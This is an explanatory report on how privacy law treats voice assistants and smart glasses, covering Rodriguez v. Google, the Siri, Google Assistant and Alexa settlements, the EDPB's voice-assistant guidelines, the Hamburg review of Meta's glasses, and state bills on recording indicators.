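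On 3 September 2025 the jury found Google liable on two privacy claims and awarded $425,651,947, just over 1% of the $31.15 billion the plaintiffs had asked for. It rejected the defence that users had consented, but it cleared Google under a Californian law against taking data from a computer without permission and awarded no punitive damages. The case covered 98 million people and 174 million devices, according to the Syracuse Law Review's *Someone is Always Watching*, so the award comes to about $4.34 a person. After the lawyers' fees reported in Law360's *'Exemplary Performance' Earns Google Users' Attys $146.8M*, that falls to about $2.85.

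### After the verdict

The plaintiffs then asked Judge Seeborg to order Google to stop collecting the data, delete what it had, destroy any algorithms built with it and hand over $2.36 billion in profits. He refused all of this in January 2026. He wrote that Google had broken the law by misrepresenting what it collected, not by collecting it, and that it had since corrected the misrepresentation.

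The correction is a notice at the top of the page that holds the switch. It states that Google can still gather and use data unconnected to a person's account, "regardless of these settings". In Seeborg's view, the old wording told users what the switch controlled but left them to work out what it did not.

The plaintiffs objected that "can" is vaguer than "will" and that the switch itself has no new explanation. Seeborg thought no reasonable user would be misled, since anyone who reads "regardless of these settings" knows the switch does not affect that data. He is probably right about people who read the notice. Someone who turned the setting off in 2019 has no reason to open the page again, and may still believe what the plaintiffs believed. Most of the speaker owners whom Malkin and colleagues surveyed had not heard of the page that lists their recordings, so many people will probably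 not see a notice on a settings page.

Google again asked for the verdict to be set aside, citing an appeal ruling in Microsoft's favour over similar analytics. It argued that collecting data without names attached cannot be "highly offensive", as the law requires. Seeborg rejected the request in late August 2026. According to Shopifreaks' *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict* (2026), he wrote that the content of the data could not be separated from Google's statement to users that it would not collect it, and that nobody had accused Microsoft of misleading anyone. MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026) reported that Google filed a notice of appeal on 21 September, so a higher court could still overturn the result.

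### Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa

No jury has had to decide what an idle voice assistant leads people to believe, because the main cases settled. *Lopez v. Apple* concerned Siri on standby. Apple had introduced "Hey Siri" in 2014 so that people could call the assistant without pressing a button, and they could reasonably expect it to record them only when they said the phrase or pressed the button. One contractor's job was to listen to recordings and judge whether Siri had been right to activate. In July 2019 the contractor told the Guardian that misactivations regularly captured sensitive conversations, as Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?* recounts. Users sued Apple within weeks.

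Apple failed to have the case dismissed in 2021 and later agreed to pay $95 million without admitting anything, according to heise online's *Siri lawsuit*. *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit* reports that Apple also agreed to delete recordings from before October 2019 and to publish a page explaining what it stores from people who choose to share recordings to improve Siri. Owners could claim up to $20 for each of five devices, according to the same article.

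Owners could claim only if they had experienced an accidental activation during a private conversation, which favoured people who had noticed one. Someone who believes that an idle phone hears nothing is unlikely to have been watching for misactivations, many of which last only a second or two. Roughly 97% of eligible people never filed a claim, according to Levine (2026) in *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You*. Siri may still have recorded them by mistake, since many probably never heard of the settlement or did not think $20 was worth the trouble.

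The case may also have strengthened the opposite error. One claim was that Siri recordings had reached advertisers, and Scientific American mentions an advert for a surgical treatment that appeared after someone discussed the treatment with a doctor. The settlement left this claim untested. Laboratory tests and the contractor's account both support the claim that Siri recorded people by accident, but neither is evidence about adverts. A reader who saw only that Apple had paid $95 million over "eavesdropping" could easily think both claims had been proven.

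Google Assistant users brought a similar case over recordings made after the assistant activated by mistake. Google settled it for $68 million, according to OpenClassActions' *$95M Apple Siri Eavesdropping Class Action Settlement*. Here too, the payment does not establish how often the assistant recorded people by mistake or what happened to the recordings.

In May 2023, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission filed a complaint alleging that Amazon kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default and did not always delete the transcripts when parents asked it to delete recordings. Amazon denied breaking the law and agreed to pay a $25 million penalty.

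Parents who pressed "delete" would have had trouble noticing such a gap. A parent who didn't know about the transcripts, like many of the users Cheng and Ramokapane interviewed, would have seen the recording disappear from the list and assumed the deletion was complete.

### What a verdict or a settlement establishes

A verdict is the strongest evidence among these outcomes, because a jury reaches it after both sides have presented witnesses and documents. The *Rodriguez* jury found that users had reasonably expected Google not to collect, save or use the data, and that Google had intentionally intruded on that expectation. Juries do not give reasons, so nobody knows for certain why this one rejected the claim about taking data without permission but found that users had not consented. The verdict also does not show how many of the 98 million people held that expectation. The court included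 them because they had turned off a setting, and nobody asked each of them why.

Settlements establish less than court rulings, since a company may pay because it expects to lose or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing. The agreement over Location History lists "findings", but the attorneys general wrote them and no court tested them. The findings are still more informative than the settlement amount alone, because they quote Google's help pages and readers can compare what Google promised with what it did.

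| Case | Who concluded that users were misled | Admission by the company | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location History, 40 states | The attorneys general, after an investigation | None | Most of Google's duties run until June 2028 |
| *Rodriguez v. Google* | A jury | None | Google's appeal is pending |
| *Lopez v. Apple* | Nobody; the case settled before trial | None | Apple's payments went out in January 2026 |
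| Google Assistant | Nobody; the case settled before trial | None | Settled for $68 million |
| Amazon, Alexa recordings | The government alleged it; no trial | None | Settled in 2023 |

### Whose reading of "off" counts

Google argued in *Rodriguez* that its own documents define what a switch means. This position has some merit, because users disagree about what a control does and a label of two or three words cannot list every kind of data. If a company had to honour every user's interpretation, it could not know what it had promised. Google also had an ordinary business reason to count the adverts it showed, and few people would expect a privacy setting to interfere with its accounting.

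The plaintiffs answered that people use a switch so they do not have to study a policy. Rodriguez testified that if he said not to collect any data, he expected it not to be collected. Seeborg objected in his 2025 order that if the switch did not affect this data, it was unclear how users could refuse to let Google collect it, except by not having a Google account.

American courts ask whether a reasonable user who read the company's explanations would think they were agreeing to the collection, rather than relying on what a particular user believed or on the company's definitions alone. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied this test in *Calhoun v. Google* (2024). The case concerned people who had chosen not to sync the Chrome browser with their Google accounts. Google had indicated in Chrome's privacy notice that it would not collect certain information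 from these users. It disclosed broader collection in its general policy, but the court held that the specific promise could bind the company.

In *Hammerling v. Google*, a case from the same year, the court instead found that users had no reasonable expectation of privacy in data about their activity in other companies' apps, because Google's policy stated that it tracked this activity and the users could point to no specific promise to the contrary. In *Rodriguez*, Google had described the data in almost the same words, but had said that users could switch off its collection.

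JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses breach of contract claims in privacy class action* (2022) reports that Seeborg dismissed the contract claims in *Rodriguez* that year, so the wording on the switch was not treated as a contract. The plaintiffs therefore had to prove that Google's conduct was highly offensive, not just that it had broken a promise.

A "reasonable user" is a legal standard, and surveys do not settle what such a person would think. Yang and colleagues' participants split almost evenly over what mute does in a video call, so a court could not use that result to decide what "mute" means. It would have to look at what the company had told users, and might treat the survey as evidence that the explanation was unclear. Google's own survey served much the same purpose in *Rodriguez*, although its participants' expectation was much clearer.

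The test also allows a company to keep its practice and change its explanation. Amazon's setting "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" still let some audio through, and Amazon listed the exceptions in its description of the setting. No court has ruled on that label. Under the reasoning in *Rodriguez*, a ruling would depend largely on whether an owner would see the exceptions while using the setting or have to look for them.

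## How privacy law treats sensing before activation

The court cases over "off" concerned data that companies had already received. A device on standby processes sound and discards it without sending any to the company, which raises the question of whether the law covers the processing itself. Lawmakers wrote the older eavesdropping and recording laws with human eavesdroppers and tape recorders in mind, and a chip that holds a few seconds of sound in memory is not obviously like either.

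### Listening, recording or neither

The argument against calling background sensing eavesdropping is that when a smart speaker checks for its wake word and doesn't find it, no person has heard the conversation and nobody can hear it later. Calling this eavesdropping would also cover hearing aids, noise-cancelling earphones and the Apple Watch feature that warns deaf wearers of sirens, since all of them process nearby sound. California's legislature took this view in SB 1130, its 2026 bill on wearables. In the text published in GovBuddy's *SB 1130* (2026), to "capture" sound means to collect it and then store it or transmit it to another person, and temporary processing does not count.

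The argument for calling this sensing "listening" is that eavesdropping happens as soon as someone overhears, even if they keep no record. In *Legal status of Apple's new watch audio "collection" feature looks problematic*, Weinstein (2026) points out that states such as California usually ban eavesdropping as well as recording, so Apple's assurance that its watch makes no recordings may not be enough. The federal wiretap statute likewise covers using a device to acquire what people say, whether or not anyone keeps it. This argument is much stronger for a watch that works out what a conversation was about than for a speaker that only checks whether someone said "Alexa".

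A rolling buffer can also be called a recording that the device soon overwrites, especially when the wearer can retrieve its contents, as with Live Rewind. On this view, a transcript is also a recording, since people who object to being recorded often mind that their words will outlast the conversation. The difficulty with this view is that almost any digital microphone briefly stores sound, including the one in a hearing aid.

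For wake-word detection, "neither" is the most convincing answer, as long as nobody can retrieve the buffer. That answer is hard to defend for Siri Recap, which listens in any ordinary sense of the word and leaves a written record. A law that applies only if the audio is kept will not cover that record.

### Consent and standby in Europe

European law can mostly avoid this argument. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, best known as the rule behind cookie banners, applies when someone stores information on a user's device or gains access to information already stored there, whether or not anyone is listening. They need the user's consent unless the storage or access is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested, or is done only to transmit a communication.

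The EDPB applied this rule to voice assistants in its Guidelines 02/2021. It adopted the final version on 7 July 2021, according to *EDPB adopts guidelines on virtual voice assistants* (2021) by CNPD, Luxembourg's privacy regulator. The guidelines consider four common uses of voice data: carrying out requests, improving the assistant's speech models, recognising people by their voices, and building profiles for advertising or personalised content.

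Article 5(3) requires consent unless the processing is strictly necessary to carry out the user's request. When someone asks a speaker for the weather, the company can retrieve the recording from the device and answer the question without asking for consent. It needs consent to use the same recording to improve its software or choose adverts. Recognising someone by voice also involves biometric data, which the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, protects more strictly.

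Article 5(3) plausibly applies during standby, before anyone has called the assistant, because a rolling buffer is information stored on the device and the directive sets no minimum storage time. But an owner who sets up a hands-free speaker has requested a service that cannot work without wake-word detection, so the exemption should normally cover the buffer. It would not cover everything a device could do with the same sound. The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues opened up compared sounds with stored fingerprints of adverts, which helped to prevent misactivations. Reporting the matches to Amazon is harder to justify as necessary for the service the owner requested.

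Trade groups disputed this use of Article 5(3) while the guidelines were still a draft. CCIA Europe (2021), which represents technology companies, argued that the article does not apply to providers that neither store data on the device nor access data stored there. EuroCommerce (2021), which represents retailers, also thought the EDPB was wrong to apply it. If the groups were right, companies could rely on legal grounds in the GDPR other than consent.

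The EDPB kept its position. According to Fox Rothschild's *European Privacy Guidelines Issued For Virtual Voice Assistants*, the EDPB added in the final version that an assistant always works through a physical device, so Article 5(3) applies whenever the assistant stores or accesses information there. CCIA Europe's objection might help a company whose microphone sent sound straight to a server, but it is less useful for defending standby, which depends on a buffer in the device.

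EuroCommerce also asked who has to inform "accidental users", such as a guest who says something that resembles the wake word. The question is reasonable, because the company doesn't know who the guest is and the guest has never seen its privacy policy.

Under the guidelines, people must be able to tell whether an assistant is active or waiting for its wake word, according to an account of the draft by the legal news site Lexgo. An Echo's light is blue after activation and red when the microphones are off, but it is dark both on standby and when the speaker has no power, so a visitor cannot tell those two states apart. A faint permanent light would help, although people might soon stop noticing it.

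The EDPB also wants companies to stop bundling assistants with services such as email and video streaming, because the combined privacy policies become too long and complex. It says people should be able to exercise their privacy rights by voice even if they have not registered with the service, which would give a guest at least one way to act on a recording.

### The light on Meta's glasses

In Germany, the Hamburg data protection authority examined what bystanders can tell from Ray-Ban Meta glasses. Its 53-page report of 10 September 2026 covers a teardown of the first generation and some checks of the second (PPC Land, 2026). The authority found that the recording light is "not easily visible", particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight (TechRadar, *'Not easily visible… particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight'*). The light worked as a signal only for people who were close to the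 wearer and looking directly at the frame.

The authority also found that on second-generation glasses the light does not come on when the wearer asks Meta's assistant about their surroundings. On the older model it glows dimly. People who look for the light therefore can't assume that nothing is being captured when the light is off, even at close range on a cloudy day.

Other findings are evidence against the belief that the glasses record everyone all the time. The glasses responded to "Hey Meta" almost only when the wearer said it. Misactivations were rare and happened only with similar-sounding words such as "metamorphosis", and the glasses could generally detect the mistake and stop recording. The authority found no active facial recognition, although the app contained empty database tables that seemed designed for it.

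The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity, such as a grandparent filming a birthday party. The authority concluded that this exemption does not reliably cover a commuter whose glasses can analyse strangers. Without the exemption, the wearer needs a legal ground for processing other people's data, as a company would. Consent is difficult because people must receive the essential facts when the collection happens, under a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court on body cameras worn by transport staff in Sweden. A light they cannot see does not provide those facts, so a wearer would have to announce the recording or wear a visible sign.

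This would be awkward for Live Rewind if Apple brought it to the EU, since its chime comes only after people have spoken.

Wearers can sometimes rely on a "legitimate interest" instead of consent, but they must weigh it against the interests of bystanders. The authority thought bystanders would usually prevail, though a blind wearer who needs navigation help might have the stronger case. MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026) summarises the result as a general bar on recording anyone outside the wearer's close family and friends. A court could disagree with this regulator's interpretation.

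Section 8 of Germany's telecommunications privacy act also bans selling devices that are disguised as everyday objects and intended to film or listen to people unnoticed, with up to two years in prison for offenders, according to Notebookcheck. In *Big Brother auf der Nase* (2026), the human rights organisation HateAid announced a criminal complaint under this law against Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and several retailers. It wants a ban on selling the second-generation Wayfarer glasses. Meta could argue that the glasses' light shows they are not intended for secret filming, but this argument is weaker if the light is hard to see.

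### One-party and all-party consent in the United States

American law on recording conversations varies by state. Under one-party consent, which federal law also follows, recording is legal if one participant agrees, and that participant can be the person recording. Louisiana is a one-party state, according to the television station WBRZ. Under all-party consent, everyone has to agree. California, for example, makes it a crime to intentionally use an electronic amplifying or recording device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication without everyone's consent.

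Suppose someone in a one-party consent state wears a watch running Siri Recap during dinner with a friend. The wearer is part of the conversation and has consented, so the summary is almost certainly legal, whether what the watch does counts as listening, recording or neither.

One-party consent does not protect the wearer if the watch summarises a conversation between two strangers at the next table, because the wearer is not part of it and neither stranger has consented. Whether the wearer has broken the law would then depend on whether the watch "acquired" the conversation, whether the strangers could reasonably expect privacy, and whether the wearer meant to pick it up. People talking loudly in a café have a weak claim to privacy, while people in a therapy session at home, like the one Cox's watch summarised, have a much stronger one.

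When a watch picks up its wearer's dinner conversation with a friend in California, the friend's lack of consent is a legal problem. Even if a court accepted Apple's claim that "no recording exists", it would still have to decide whether using the watch this way was eavesdropping. The wearer could argue that people can't eavesdrop on their own conversations, and that the friend would have no complaint about a diary entry written that night. The friend could reply that a diary contains what a person remembers, whereas the phone turned the speech picked up by the watch into text and sent a condensed version to Apple's servers.

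Both arguments are plausible, and no court appears to have chosen between them. Rijo reports that lawyers in several states have asked whether the law treats Siri Recap as listening in. California's law does not protect conversations that the participants could reasonably expect others to overhear, so the wearer takes less legal risk in a crowded restaurant than in a friend's kitchen. Asking the friend first carries less risk than relying on either setting.

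### State bills on recording indicators

California's SB 1130 would have required wearables sold from 2028 to have a light, sound or other indicator prominent enough to alert a reasonable person nearby. It would also have banned disabling the indicator, or using a wearable to record people without their explicit consent in private areas of shops and offices. Violating either ban would have carried penalties of up to a year in jail and a $1,500 fine. An analysis for the California State Assembly cited popular influencers who used Meta glasses to film their attempts to pick up women.

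Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. He considered its definition of a wearable recording device too broad and noted that the state already bans recording people in private spaces without consent, according to *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses* (Austin, 2026). *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (Sataua, 2026) reports that he agreed invasive uses "demand a legislative response" but objected that the bill could cover smartwatches. His office would not say whether he would support a narrower version.

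Newsom was right that the bill covered watches, since it applied to nearly any wearable that can record sound or send it to another device. But it would probably have done little about Siri Recap, which does not keep audio or send it to anyone but the wearer. An Apple Watch would have needed an indicator for ordinary recordings, but that indicator could have stayed off while the watch summarised conversations all day. California's existing law may not cover those summaries either, which would make it a weaker substitute for the bill than the veto suggests.

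The Louisiana Legislature passed a law, *House Bill No. 410* (2026), that covers transcription as well as recording, so deleting the audio would not get around it. However, the law applies only to glasses and only to conversations the wearer takes part in, and it exempts wearers in their own home, workplace or vehicle. Anyone who sues has to show that the recording and its dissemination caused them actual damage, which would be hard for someone who only learns that a transcript exists.

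Pennsylvania state representative Joe Ciresi proposed requiring a visible indicator on all smart glasses, according to Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Ciresi introduces bill requiring smart glasses to have visible indicator when recording*. Sataua reports that a House committee advanced a bill with this requirement in October 2026. The bill would also stop glasses from using biometric data to identify people other than the user.

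| State measure | Main requirement | Would it cover a watch that keeps only text? | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1130 | An indicator on wearables, and consent in private areas of businesses | It covers the watch, but probably not the summaries | Vetoed on 30 September 2026 |
| Louisiana, Act 965 (HB 410) | Notice before glasses record or transcribe a conversation | No | In force since 1 August 2026 |
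| Pennsylvania, HB 2603 | A visible indicator on smart glasses | No | A House committee advanced a bill with this requirement in October 2026 |

### What each remedy could correct

Clearer notice could correct either mistake about standby by explaining that an idle speaker senses sound but normally sends none of it. The usual objection is that people don't take notices in. Tran (2026) remarks in *This Encounter is Being Recorded* that we have heard "This call is being recorded" so often that we no longer hear it. Few people go looking for company notices, either.

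Louisiana's required notice is better because the wearer must give it to everyone taking part in the conversation, but the wearer still decides whether to record. The bill originally required everyone's consent, according to Louisiana Illuminator's *Rise of ‘manfluencers’ leads Louisiana to propose update to its in-person recording* (2026). Under the final version, a person who dislikes being recorded can only object or stop talking.

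A visible indicator is mainly for bystanders who assume that nothing is recording them. It could also reassure those who think that smart glasses are always filming, but only if it came on every time the camera was used, including when an assistant used it to answer a question. California's proposed standard, that the indicator would alert a reasonable person nearby, is demanding, since fewer than half of the people in Portnoff and colleagues' experiment noticed a webcam light right in front of them.

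In *Out, damned spot! Precautionary regulation could threaten the future of wearable AI*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute objects that SB 1130 regulated a technology rather than the harm, because someone filming with a smartphone in the same place would not have broken its rules. It also argues that the bill's exemption for assistive devices left the status of ordinary smart glasses unclear when a disabled person relies on them. This ambiguity is a real drafting problem, but the smartphone comparison overlooks that bystanders can usually see someone holding up a phone, whereas glasses without a light give no such warning.

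A hardware cut-off for the microphone could reassure people who believe that a muted speaker is still recording, provided they know how the cut-off works. It does not help people who believe that a speaker on standby picks up no sound, since they see no reason to use it. Neither SB 1130 nor Louisiana's law includes a hardware cut-off. On a watch, a cut-off would have a serious drawback, because a deaf wearer who used it would also lose the siren warnings.

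Opt-in defaults make the common assumption true, so nobody has to learn anything. Someone who assumes that a friend's new Apple Watch is not summarising their conversation will be right unless the friend has turned the feature on. In Europe, by contrast, Meta trains AI on people's interactions with its assistant unless they opt out. The Hamburg authority concluded that Meta generally has no legal basis for training on data about bystanders who appear in those interactions.

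The main weakness of opt-in defaults is that the device's owner also chooses for bystanders. Companies object that collecting fewer recordings could make it harder to reduce misactivations, because voice assistants depend on large collections of real speech, as the privacy consultancy Aphaia notes.

A legal limit on retention would similarly make more users' beliefs correct, because many of the speaker owners whom Malkin and colleagues surveyed wrongly thought that companies kept recordings only temporarily. People who think companies keep everything forever would also have a definite deletion date to check. But a limit would not affect what a device senses or sends, and immediate deletion would leave owners with no history to search for misactivations.

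A limit also has to cover every copy of the data. The Hamburg authority found that deleting all chats with the assistant in Meta's app left the same questions in a separate voice log, and that withdrawing permission to store recordings did not remove the old ones. Personal data used for training may also remain in the AI model, and people can sometimes extract it long after the company has deleted the recording.
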